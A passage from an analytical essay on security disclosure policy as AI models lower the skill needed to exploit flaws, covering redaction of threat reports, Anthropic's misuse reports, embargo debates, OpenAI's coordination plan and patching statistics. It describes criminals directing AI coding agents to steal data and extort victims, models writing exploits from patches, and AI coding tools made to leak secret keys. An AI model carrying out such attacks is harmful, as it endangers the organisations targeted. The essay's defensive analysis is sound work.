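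| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A firm can release two versions of one report, such as one marked clear for the public and one marked amber that includes the attacker's code. Recipients mostly respect the labels because they want to keep receiving reports, but a label can't prevent someone from forwarding the file. The rules are also now easy to break by accident, because pasting an amber report into an outside company's chatbot arguably shares it with that company.

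Publishers can describe what code does instead of printing it, print only the lines that help defenders recognise it, or replace it with a detection rule. Screenshots used to discourage copying, but many models can read text in pictures. Publishers also "defang" web addresses by adding brackets or other characters, which prevents accidental clicks but does not hide the addresses from attackers.

Flores and colleagues, who had a model use a Trend Micro report to imitate Earth Alux's malware, advise publishers to test a draft for misuse before releasing it. This is good advice, but publishers should also test the model without the draft, a control that Flores and colleagues' own experiment lacked. Suppose a firm gives a model 20 tries at a harmless stand-in for the attack, and it succeeds 3 times without the draft, 11 times with the full draft and 4 times with one passage removed. The draft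 adds eight successes, and removing the passage takes away seven of them. If the model had succeeded 10 times without the draft, the full draft would have added only one success, and there would be little reason to cut anything.

A commercial model may refuse the task, so the firm should also test an open-weight model. It should repeat the test for reports that will stay online for years, since next year's models may be able to use a passage that this year's could not. By then other people will have copied the report, so the firm can do little except learn from the result.

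### What Anthropic left out of its misuse reports

AI companies face a similar problem when they describe how criminals used their models. They can see the instructions an attacker gave the model, which security firms rarely can, and another attacker could reuse some of them.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) covers ten cases in which people misused Claude or tried to. In the longest, a criminal used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations. Anthropic replaced the criminal's instructions with "simulated" versions that have short descriptions in square brackets where the sensitive parts would be, so readers learn that there was a list of tools but not which tools were on it. It sent technical indicators from the case to partners privately.

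One criminal gave an AI agent a file describing preferred methods of attack. According to Anthropic, the agent still made tactical and strategic decisions itself. So at least one attacker thought a written description of attack behaviour was worth giving to a model, although the file contained the attacker's own preferences and was not a published threat report.

Anthropic was less cautious in another case study, about a person who sold ransomware that Claude had helped write. It printed the seller's website and contact address and named the techniques the product used to avoid detection. The address could help an investigator connect the seller with other crimes, but it could also help a customer find the seller. The technique names help defenders check their coverage, but they also give someone who wants to build ransomware the right terms to search for. Anthropic could have sent the contact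 details to partners instead, as it did with the indicators from the extortion case, and lost very little.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. This time the main complaint was that Anthropic had published too little. CyberScoop quotes the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that the report had no indicators of compromise (IOCs) and gave outsiders little way to check it. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that Anthropic hadn't given defenders "a single IOC" or a hint about how it had identified the group.

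Publishing indicators might identify victims or show the group how much Anthropic had seen. These are better reasons to leave them out than fear of copycats, since indicators hardly help anyone build a new attack. SC Media notes that about two months passed between detection in mid-September and publication on 13 November, and suggests that coordination with victims may explain the gap. By then the group had probably abandoned many of its servers, but with a list of them, defenders could still have searched old records for signs of the group.

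Beaumont also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. If so, leaving out the indicators harmed defenders less than it seems, since their existing tools might already catch such techniques. But without the indicators, defenders still couldn't tell whether a break-in was part of this campaign.

Anthropic has benefited from other people's disclosures. In one case in the August report, about North Koreans fraudulently getting remote jobs, it found many of the accounts through public reporting and then more through private sharing. In another, its automated systems banned two accounts before their North Korean owners sent any prompts. The owners were using addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported, which probably helped. Publishing indicators in the November report might have let other AI companies do the same, although Anthropic could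 also have sent indicators to those companies privately.

Anthropic's September *Threat intelligence report* (2026) says that using an agent to run attacks, a method Anthropic described in November 2025, has since become more widespread. This doesn't show that attackers learned the method from Anthropic, since the idea is fairly obvious to anyone who already uses an agent to write software.

### Can a model do the redacting?

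Redacting a long report by hand is slow. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners, and 14 thought AI could help find and remove private information. Fourteen also doubted that it would do so correctly.

To test this, the researchers took five published incident reports, averaging about 5,400 words, and added an invented victim's names, email addresses, machine names and internal network addresses where they would naturally appear. They also added ten phrases about the victim's industry, size and region that together could narrow the victim down to a few organisations. After using one report to tune the instructions, they tested three models on the other four, which contained 92 identifying details. The models had to remove the victim's details and keep the attacker's, even though the two sides' machine names look alike.

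Each model did the job under two sets of instructions, one putting the victim's privacy first and one putting the usefulness of the report first:

| Model and priority | Identifying details missed, of 92 | Other details wrongly removed | Descriptive phrases removed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, privacy | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, privacy | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| GLM 5.2, privacy | 3 | 11 | 7 |
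| Claude Opus 4.8, usefulness | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, usefulness | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| GLM 5.2, usefulness | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Vasan and colleagues conclude that the models remove too much when told to protect privacy and leak when told to preserve usefulness. The leaks match this pattern for two of the three models, and all three kept more of the descriptive phrases when usefulness came first. But only GPT-5.5 made fewer wrongful removals under the usefulness instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 made 12, compared with 1 under the privacy instructions, so the privacy instructions were better for this model on every measure in the table. A publisher might therefore get a more useful report by asking for privacy. This result is surprising, and the test covered only four reports, so it should be repeated on more.

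The totals don't show how serious each error is. One missed email address can identify the victim, so even GLM 5.2's three misses under the privacy instructions could have exposed the victim in up to three of the four reports. Removing a stock phrase counts the same as removing the attacker's server address, which may be the most useful item in the report. Under the privacy instructions, each identifying detail was caught by at least one of the three models. Removing everything that any model flagged would therefore have prevented every leak, but also deleted at least 50 details that identified nobody.

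Whether to remove some details has no correct answer. When told to keep reports useful, all three models missed the same three internal addresses. Such an address can identify the victim's network, but it can also show the attacker's route through it. Vasan and colleagues argue that publishers need written policies on which details a report must keep, because using a better model won't settle the question.

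Sending an unredacted report to an outside company discloses the information the publisher wants to protect. GLM 5.2, which did about as well at redaction as the two commercial models, can run on the publisher's own machines.

The researchers didn't ask the model to remove details that would help an attacker, so none of this shows whether a model can. That is probably harder than sorting machine names, because somebody can look up whether a name belongs to the victim or the attacker, while the same sentence about a gang's methods may help a defender write a detection and a beginner plan an attack. A fair test would give the original and redacted versions to defenders and to models acting as attackers, then measure how much the redactions hindered each group.

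### Deadlines and early warnings

People who publish flaws rely more on timing than on redaction. Google's Project Zero normally gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. Otherwise, it publishes at the end of the 90 days. The vendor gets only seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

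The deadline exists because a vendor told privately about a flaw may otherwise have little reason to hurry. The extra 30 days serve a different purpose, and they have probably lost some of their value because attackers have the patch from the first day. Anthropic's Firefox experiment showed that a model can write some exploits from the patch alone.

In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that a flaw exists within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Google wanted to help companies that build a supplier's code into their own products. These companies often learn of a fix late, so their users can remain exposed long after the supplier has fixed the flaw.

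As the PHP case showed, skilled people with a model may need little more than the name of a product. Naming a major operating system gives attackers almost no help, because they already expect to find flaws there. But if the product is a small library that nobody had examined, several teams could start looking at it right away. Project Zero could reduce this risk by naming famous products at once and obscure ones later, but customers of obscure component makers are the least likely to hear about a fix in other ways.

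Microsoft limits who gets early details of security flaws. Its Active Protections Program tells security companies about flaws shortly before the patches come out, so that they can prepare ways to block attacks. In 2025, after the attacks on SharePoint Server, some researchers suspected that someone in the programme had leaked details. Microsoft then stopped giving early proof-of-concept code to members in countries, including China, whose laws require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members now get a more general written description when the patches are released.

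Saebo and colleagues' tests suggest that withholding a proof of concept gives some protection, although models often wrote exploits without one. The models in those tests could read the source code, which is seldom possible with Microsoft's products, so the proof of concept may matter more there. However, delaying the description until the day of the patch probably gives more protection than withholding the proof of concept, because a company that receives the description that day has no head start on anyone.

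All these schedules work only if somebody can write the patches in time. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* gives Anthropic's figures for the first six weeks of Project Glasswing, in which selected partners use its Mythos model to look for flaws. They found more than 23,000 suspected flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects. More than 1,500 of those rated high or critical were confirmed, and almost 100 had patches.

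At that pace, a little over 200 would have patches after 90 days. The pace probably rose as maintainers caught up, and the deadlines didn't all start on the same day, so this isn't a forecast. But it shows why a 90-day rule is hard to apply to so many findings. Publishing more than a thousand unpatched flaws would help attackers, while extending every deadline would remove the pressure on maintainers to patch them.

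### Do embargoes still protect users?

Some open-source maintainers think the private period before a flaw is disclosed has become a danger. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026), a public mailing list discussion from April into May, Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, which would make an embargo pointless. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed and said maintainers should treat such flaws as already public.

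Willy Tarreau, who created the traffic-management program HAProxy, said he was increasingly removing unneeded details from commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to each change, then merging the fix and releasing a new version. He thought embargoes now harm security because they leave users exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He argued that a stronger model doesn't change this much, because a determined attacker can run a small model several times.

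Bachmeyer's reasoning goes too far. Two people who ask a model similar questions may get similar answers, but the second person still has to pick the same program, pay for the search and recognise the real flaw among the false ones. However, the PHP case suggests that rediscovery can be likely in software that many people are examining.

Whether an embargo reduces users' exposure depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw before it ends. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users take an average of 14 days to install a fix if the project releases it at once. A 30-day embargo lets distributors prepare tested packages, which cuts the average to seven days. But if attackers find the flaw during the embargo, on average halfway through, users are exposed for another 15 days. The embargo saves seven days and risks 15, so it reduces average exposure as long as the chance of rediscovery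 is below 7/15, or about 47%.

With a ten-day embargo, rediscovery would add only five days of exposure on average. If distributors could prepare the packages in ten days, the embargo would be worthwhile even with attackers certain to find the flaw. Tarreau's argument is therefore a better reason to shorten embargoes than to abolish them. Counting days also makes embargoes look worse than they are, because a flaw found privately may be known to only one group, while a public patch is available to every attacker at once. But waiting doesn't help projects whose users install updates directly from the developers, since no distributor needs time to prepare.

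Removing details from a commit message is a mild form of redaction that probably delays only attackers who aren't reading the code. In spring 2026, developers published the raw fix for a serious flaw and agreed to say nothing about its importance for a few days. An outsider noticed the change, understood it and told the public, which ended the embargo. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's similar worry that agents can work from such public clues. Vague messages also make work harder for defenders, because distributors who maintain older versions have to recognise which changes are security fixes, and administrators need a reason to install an update today instead of next month.

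The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, has decided to send reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to a public tracker and keep only the more serious ones private. Bressers (2026) welcomed the decision in *Dear Open Source Developers*, and much of his argument concerns the burden that embargoes place on maintainers. During an embargo, they can't put the fix in their public code, run their usual automated tests on it or ask the community to review it. They also have to keep track of who knows what about each flaw, and many are volunteers who now receive far more reports than before.

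Bressers calls his predictions speculation and says public reports will create new problems. One likely problem is that somebody has to judge a flaw's severity before deciding whether to report it publicly or privately. If a reporter rates a critical flaw as medium, everyone can read about it before a patch exists. Attackers can also sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Still, a public report that somebody fixes this week may well be safer than a private one that waits for months.

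### Red Hat's answer

Red Hat, which sells and supports a version of Linux for companies, defended coordination in October 2026. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argued that the speed at which AI finds and exploits flaws doesn't remove the need for a process run by people and based on trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in more detail. After a flaw is found, specialists still have to confirm it, work out its real effects, write a reliable fix and tell operators what to do, which requires researchers, developers and distributors to trust one another.

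Red Hat has a commercial interest in this argument, since customers pay it for tested updates. But its work also shows why a private period is useful. A developer may be finished after fixing the current version of a program, while a distributor still has to adapt that fix to several older versions that hospitals and banks run. *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways* (Wilson, 2026) discusses a case in which researchers disclosed an exploit before Linux distributions had their patches ready. People using those distributions then had to wait for patches while attackers could already study the exploit.

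The two sides agree that there is no point in keeping a known flaw secret. Red Hat moves to immediate public disclosure if information leaks before the agreed date, and Stanley and Bachmeyer want to treat a flaw as leaked from the moment a model finds it. They disagree about how likely it is that an attacker already has the flaw, and nobody has good figures for that. Vendors could produce some by counting how often a second person reports the same flaw during an embargo. This would miss attackers, who don't send in reports, but it would show which kinds of software have flaws that are rediscovered most often.

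Even a short embargo can also give defenders useful time. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, says that his employer, the security company Semgrep, once had less than 24 hours' notice of a serious flaw and used it to add protections to its product and prepare messages to customers. Then another company published about six hours early, before the vendor had released a patch. Space Rogue was angry because embargoes depend on trust, and a company that breaks one for publicity makes others less willing to share. Chainguard's early release of the PHP fix was better justified, but it strained that trust in a similar way.

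### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI drew up its own plan from the PHP response, in which it had led a group of maintainers, researchers and security companies for two months. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* presents the work as a model for similar cases, and Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways round the patch and for related flaws.
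2. Organisations that need time to prepare get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, and a security company might write rules to block attacks.
3. The group informs governments. For PHP, these included the White House, the US agency CISA and international partners.
4. Once the fix and the schedule are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
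5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

Early access depends on whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final decision. Each participant gets only the information its job requires, which may be a few indicators for one and a working exploit for another. Biologists have tried similar tiered access, but here the restrictions last weeks instead of years, which makes them much easier to manage.

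The plan does more to limit what a leak could contain than to prevent one. A participant who has only a few network indicators can't pass on an exploit. But any participant can reveal that something is coming, and OpenAI accepts that even limited details can expose a flaw. The fourth stage lets many more people know this just before the release. Moussouris expects AI-assisted auditing to produce many more multi-party disclosures, so the same distributors may soon be keeping dozens of these secrets at once.

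Zorz reports that the group would reconsider the schedule if attackers exploit the flaw, if news of it leaks, if a public patch reveals it or if slow repairs increase the danger to users. These are sensible triggers, but "exploit" needs a definition. The Foundation and Chainguard argued in October over whether failed attempts should count, and the next group could too. Groups would be wise to settle beforehand who decides and how quickly everyone can release.

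OpenAI also leaves some of the hardest questions open, including how long the private period should last and how to weigh the benefit of telling many people early against the risk of a leak. Each extra week seems to need its own justification, judging by the invented figures above.

The third stage has a risk that the others don't, because an agency that hears of an unpatched flaw can warn hospitals about it or use it to spy. Melissa Hathaway, a former US cybersecurity official, wants governments to take a larger part in disclosure, but her article's abstract also recognises the tension between their offensive and defensive interests (reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*). Microsoft restricted some companies' access because their governments require them to hand over such information, and companies in other countries may have similar doubts about the agencies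 OpenAI wants to inform.

### What governments learn and what they publish

Some laws now require companies to tell authorities things they might not tell the public. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers of the most advanced AI models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the office will publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

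SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly, and most involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. The extortion and fraud cases in Anthropic's August report would probably not qualify, so the company can largely decide whether to publish such cases. When a large developer removes details from its published safety documents, the law requires it to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Security firms could usefully do the same. Readers would then know that a detail exists and whom to ask for it, but attackers would know this too.

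Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product to warn a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours. The manufacturer must send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. None of these goes straight to the public, but the manufacturer must separately tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do. It must also publish information about flaws it has fixed, but can delay this in justified cases until users have had a chance to update.

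These rules give authorities an early view of attacks without giving everyone else the technical details. They also gather information about unpatched flaws in one place, making it a very attractive target for spies.

### Three questions for each detail

A publisher can decide separately about each part of a report. Withholding a part makes most sense when an attacker can't get it from the patch or somewhere else, a defender doesn't need it to detect or stop the attack, and withholding it would protect people for a long time.

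In the table, an asterisk marks an answer that rests on a measurement or a documented case. The others are judgements.

| Element | Can an attacker get it elsewhere? | Does a defender need it? | How long does silence protect anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server addresses and file fingerprints | Mostly not, but they are of little use in building an attack | Yes, to block attacks and search old records* | Hardly at all, except where the list would identify a victim |
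| Description of the attacker's behaviour | Partly, since models know many common techniques* | Yes, because it outlasts the indicators* | Perhaps months, until the attacker changes methods or another firm publishes |
| Product name and fixed version | Yes, from the vendor's release | Yes, to know what to update | Until the patch, and even a hint can end the protection early* |
| Location and type of the flaw | Often from the patch, if the code is open* | Sometimes, to judge urgency or find past attacks | Hours or days for open code*, perhaps longer for closed code |
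| Working exploit | Models can often write one from the code and a description* | Rarely, mainly for testing | At least days if the flaw is hard to exploit* |
| The difficult lines of an attacker's code | Uncertain, and it depends on the model | Rarely, if a detection rule can replace them | Until somebody else publishes or rediscovers them |
| An attacker's exact instructions to a model | Sometimes, by trial and error | Mainly other AI companies | Until companies change their safeguards |
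| The victim's identity | Sometimes, from clues about industry and region | Almost never | As long as the victim wants privacy |

Most of the evidence is in the first column. Researchers have measured what models can do with a patch or a short description, so publishers know a fair amount about what attackers can recover, but much less about what defenders lose. For example, the asterisk for behaviour descriptions is based on Kabra and colleagues' comparison of detection plans, which a model drafted and nobody had used during a real attack. The time estimates are weaker still because they come from only a few cases.

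The answers can also conflict. For some flaws, attackers can easily rebuild a working exploit, which suggests that withholding it is pointless. But few defenders need the exploit, so withholding it does little harm, and a publisher should usually hold it back for a while even if the benefit is small. By contrast, behaviour descriptions may help a beginner who uses an AI model quite a lot, but removing them would deprive defenders of the part of the report with the most lasting value.

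In the imaginary report on Grey Heron, the firm should keep the server addresses, the two pages on the gang's methods and the advice to install ClinicDesk 4.2. It can also include the dozen lines of code if they show only the gang's naming habits. If they contain the difficult step, it can publish a detection rule instead and give the code to trusted analysts under an amber label. It should test the rule as well as the prose, because a rule precise enough to recognise the difficult step may also describe how to write it.

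## Would defenders be better off publishing less?

Security publishers could release fewer reports and notices, as well as trimming details from those they publish. Whether that would leave defenders better off depends on who gains more from each publication, attackers or defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out a way to compare these gains for AI research. OpenAI had recently delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and they thought both OpenAI and its critics had relied too readily on ideas from computer security.

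### Who gains from a publication?

Publishing a finding does little for attackers who already know it, can work it out or can get it from one another. It also does little for those who can't understand or apply it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the finding but not to make it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders would have the knowledge anyway, whether they can understand and apply it, whether an effective fix exists, and how easily that fix will reach everyone at risk.

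Some authors advise researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do, and to ignore the chance that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. That advice fits the question of whether defenders should publish less, which is also about the field as a whole.

By this reasoning, publishing software flaws usually favours defenders. Vendors can often fix a flaw within weeks by writing a patch, which many programs install automatically. Door locks are harder to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that in 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where such publications were normal.

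The table applies these questions to the imaginary report on the Grey Heron gang and to a short notice about the flaw in ClinicDesk:

| | Report on Grey Heron | Notice about ClinicDesk | What models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can attackers get it elsewhere? | Common techniques, yes; the gang's own habits, mostly not | Often, from the patch | They make rediscovery easier |
| Can attackers use it? | Mainly experienced ones | Those who can write an exploit | They reduce the skill required |
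| Can defenders get it elsewhere? | Rarely, unless the gang has attacked them | Hardly ever | Little, for a dental practice |
| Can defenders use it? | Yes, if somebody turns it into a detection | Yes, if they know they run ClinicDesk | They may write detections faster |
| Does a fix exist and spread? | There is no single fix | Yes, but each practice must install it | Patches may come sooner, but somebody still has to install them |

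The usual argument for disclosure fits the notice much better than the report. Version 4.2 removes the flaw in ClinicDesk, but no update stops a receptionist from trusting someone who claims to be a supplier. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People have good reasons for recognising one another by voice, so society can't simply patch the habit.

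Models probably lower both ends of the Goldilocks zone. In an invented example, an attacker once needed a skill of 60 out of 100 to exploit a flaw from a notice and 90 to find it unaided, so the notice mattered to people between 60 and 90. If a model lowers these thresholds to 20 and 70, the zone is wider and contains far more people, because beginners outnumber experts. If a later model lowers them to 10 and 15, the notice matters to almost nobody. The exploit-writing tests suggest that open-source software is moving towards this third stage. Threat reports and closed software may still be in the second, where publishing is most dangerous.

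### The older dispute

Security professionals argued about this long before language models existed. On mailing lists such as Bugtraq, researchers practised full disclosure, publishing flaws at once, sometimes with exploit code and before a patch existed. Supporters said this forced vendors to act, and opponents said it left users defenceless.

A related dispute concerned public attack tools. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who runs the company's simulated attacks on clients, thinks both sides have a point. Free tools make attacks easier, and state hackers began using one, Mimikatz, almost as soon as it came out. But defenders need the same tools for testing, and capable attackers would build their own anyway.

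In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), the economists Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used 14 honeypots, which are decoy machines with no legitimate users, to count attempts to exploit 328 flaws. They collected data during nine periods of up to a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws became public or received patches during that time, so the researchers could compare attacks before and after.

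In the simplest comparison, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per machine per day. A regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws put the increase at only 0.11. The larger figure seems to include a sign error. In January 2003, average daily attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 between two periods, but the calculation counts this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting this reduces the 0.74 to about 0.25. Both methods still suggest that publication attracted some extra attacks, but the effect was probably small.

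Arora and colleagues also found that the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication for flaws with a patch and 40 days for flaws without one. They concluded that patches help attackers write exploits. That is plausible, but attackers may also have preferred the kinds of product whose vendors release patches quickly. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few popular targets could strongly influence all these averages. The honeypots recorded attempted attacks rather than damage, so if most users had installed the patch, attacks could have increased while harm fell.

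Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 analysis by some of the same researchers, which found that vendors released patches sooner when disclosure came earlier. This supports the old argument for putting pressure on vendors, but it doesn't show how soon users installed those patches.

A later study by Ransbotham and Mitra used far more data, 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms. They describe it in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016), a post for LSE Business Review. They compared full disclosure with limited disclosure, another name for coordinated disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks began and ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. Ransbotham and Mitra think the attacks ended sooner because defenders had put countermeasures in place, and they don't regard the results as a clear case for limited disclosure.

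But the same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, when more machines are unprotected. The abstract of the full paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), reports that full disclosure also spread attacks to more of the target systems. An earlier paper on 960 clients of one security provider, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found that this increase was slight and that there were slightly fewer attacks in total.

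The 2015 paper also found that full disclosure sped up attacks more when researchers were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security teams. If that is still true, full disclosure became riskier during 2026, as monthly disclosures roughly doubled between January and August.

Both sets of data predate language models, so the effects may be much larger or smaller now. Waits of 16 and 40 days already look long beside the Rapid7 data that Pogorelec (2026) reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. Neither study compares publishing with never publishing. Under the limited disclosure that Ransbotham and Mitra studied, the public still finds out eventually. Both studies are better evidence about when to publish than about whether to publish.

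### Would private groups work better?

Fussell used to think that sharing among professionals was usually worth the risk, but he doubts it will be for much longer. Six years ago, an inexperienced attacker who read about a new technique still had to set up a laboratory, work through failures and practise, which gave defenders time to prepare. Now a model can do much of that work, and Fussell notes that every public blog post or conference recording can become training data for the next model.

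He expects introductory material to remain public while the most advanced work moves into invitation-only groups. He already sees speakers describing techniques without releasing their code, and toolmakers checking who their customers are.

The exploit tests support Fussell's claim about the delay, at least for software flaws. But the filtering experiment showed that keeping material out of training data isn't enough, so a private group also has to keep its work from anyone who might paste it into a model.

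Keeping a flaw secret is difficult even for intelligence agencies. US agencies knew of a flaw in Microsoft's software, kept it secret and exploited it with a tool called EternalBlue, which then leaked. The security firm Netragard uses the case to argue against exposing flaws, since the public problem began only after the leak. But secrecy had not made the flaw harmless, because the agencies were using it, and the leak gave other attackers a finished tool. The first large attack came 59 days after Microsoft released a patch, so many of the victims would have been safe if they had installed it.

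One gain Fussell lists is that good techniques will stay effective for longer. This helps his team, because testers need methods that still work. But a technique stays effective because most defenders can't yet stop it, and a criminal who discovers it independently benefits too. Private sharing helps defenders in general only if the group's members use what they learn to protect people outside it.

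Fussell accepts that newcomers will find it harder to learn the trade, and that security vendors who relied on public research will have to pay for private partnerships. Robert McArdle of Trend Micro told Williams that private sharing would create "a second-class tier of defenders", because the people who most need the information often don't have a partnership with a large vendor.

This objection is stronger for some defenders than for others. A dental practice wouldn't read a four-page report on Grey Heron. It depends on its antivirus product and its IT contractor, and may lose nothing if the antivirus company belongs to a group that still receives such reports. The contractor would probably lose more, as would a town council or a small hospital's only security analyst, because they can use a public report but are unlikely to be invited to join the group.

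### The arguments for publishing anyway

Tim Chase, a security chief at Orca Security, told Williams that attackers will share information with one another regardless of what defenders do, so silence would "just blind the good guys". He would still share some details about critical infrastructure only with verified participants.

Chase is right about experienced gangs, some of which already use exploits that were never public. But the beginners whom a report and a model together seem likely to help most may not belong to the private groups where attackers share information. Publishing less therefore probably wouldn't stop the best attackers, but it might stop some beginners.

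Douglas McKee of Rapid7 defends publishing even exploit code. In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, he argues that well-resourced attackers will write their own exploits whatever researchers do. If nobody publishes one, defenders can't see how the attack behaves or test whether their protections stop it. He adds that security vendors can now give a proof of concept to a model and have detection rules within seconds.

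This is the best argument for sharing exploits with defenders, but it doesn't show that everyone needs them. A vendor that writes rules for thousands of customers could get the code under an agreement. McKee's opening example also counts against his argument. In December 2025, attackers used public exploit code for a flaw called React2Shell, and within hours they had targeted more than 50 organisations. He recognises that reckless disclosure causes harm and wants a middle ground. He gives no data for his claim that a model can write rules in seconds, and those rules may still need days of testing for false alarms.

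Trend Micro has been unusually open about the risk. It used one of its own reports to get a model to imitate malware. Flores and colleagues still write that the benefits of detailed publications "significantly outweigh the risks". McArdle told Technology Magazine that the benefits "far outweigh" the risks, but told Williams, more cautiously, that publication "probably still benefits defenders more than attackers".

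Defenders would probably not be better off publishing less, but this is a judgement. Flores and colleagues give good reasons why publication helps, including awareness and preparation, but they don't count the attacks that reports prevented or made possible. Trend Micro also has a commercial interest in publishing, since research attracts customers. For a publisher, McArdle's own test is more useful: whether the reader really needs a low-level detail or it is there to show off the analysis.

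### What if defenders don't act on what they read?

The case for open publication assumes that defenders act on what they learn, but many do so slowly. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days to patch others. The data, from February 2026, cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years.

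Verizon's annual breach study gives a shorter median of 43 days for known exploited flaws, up from 32 the year before. Verizon appears to count from when an organisation's scanner detects the flaw, while Moody's counts from disclosure, which may explain some of the difference. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the share of these flaws that were completely fixed fell from 38% to 26% in 2025, across more than 13,000 organisations.

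The fall doesn't necessarily mean that defenders are doing less. The median organisation had 11 such flaws to fix in 2024 and 16 in 2025. If it fixed the average share each year, it fixed about four both times (38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about 4.2). This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it fits Abbasi's claim in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. His company, Qualys, supplied more than a billion patching records for the study.

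*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 86% to 97% of the serious flaws still open at 1,293 firms were at least 90 days old. But a snapshot of open flaws leaves out those that firms fixed quickly. Suppose a firm gets ten new flaws a day, fixes nine of them within ten days and takes 1,000 days to fix the tenth. It will usually have about 1,090 open flaws, and 910 of them (83%) will be over 90 days old, even though it fixes 90% promptly. These numbers are invented, but they show that the finding is compatible with firms fixing most flaws quickly.

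Publicizing a flaw doesn't always make firms patch it quickly. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2024), in *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements*, found that disclosing fixes for severe flaws "does not jolt all firms into installing them". The effort of updating also mattered, including whether the software ran on a cloud platform and whether the update was minor or a major overhaul. In the Moody's data, firms patched known exploited flaws 20 days sooner than other flaws at the median. Warnings may have caused this difference, but exploited flaws may also be more severe or in products that are easier to update.

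By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, the case for disclosure is weaker when a fix exists but users are slow to install it. That alone doesn't justify silence, because attackers would still have the patch and users would have less reason to install it. If publishers held back technical details for 30 days, more than half of the flaws in the Moody's data would still be open when the delay ended. To protect most users, publishers would have to wait many months, and defenders who would have acted quickly would go without the information in the meantime.

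In Coker (2026), *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, Dick O'Brien of Symantec advises organisations to assume that attackers will exploit their flaws and to prepare defences that don't depend on patches. If organisations take this advice, detailed reports will become more valuable to them. They need only the product's name and the fixed version to install a patch, but if they can't patch in time, they need to know what the attack looks like and what else might block it.

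### What silence cost users of AI coding tools

Some AI companies recently learned of flaws in their tools and didn't announce them. The researcher Aonan Guan found that outsiders could make three AI tools for software projects reveal secret access keys. The tools came from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, all three companies paid him for his reports, but none issued an advisory or a CVE.

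Anthropic paid $100, rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, and updated the security section of its documentation. GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue and later paid $500. Google didn't disclose what it paid.

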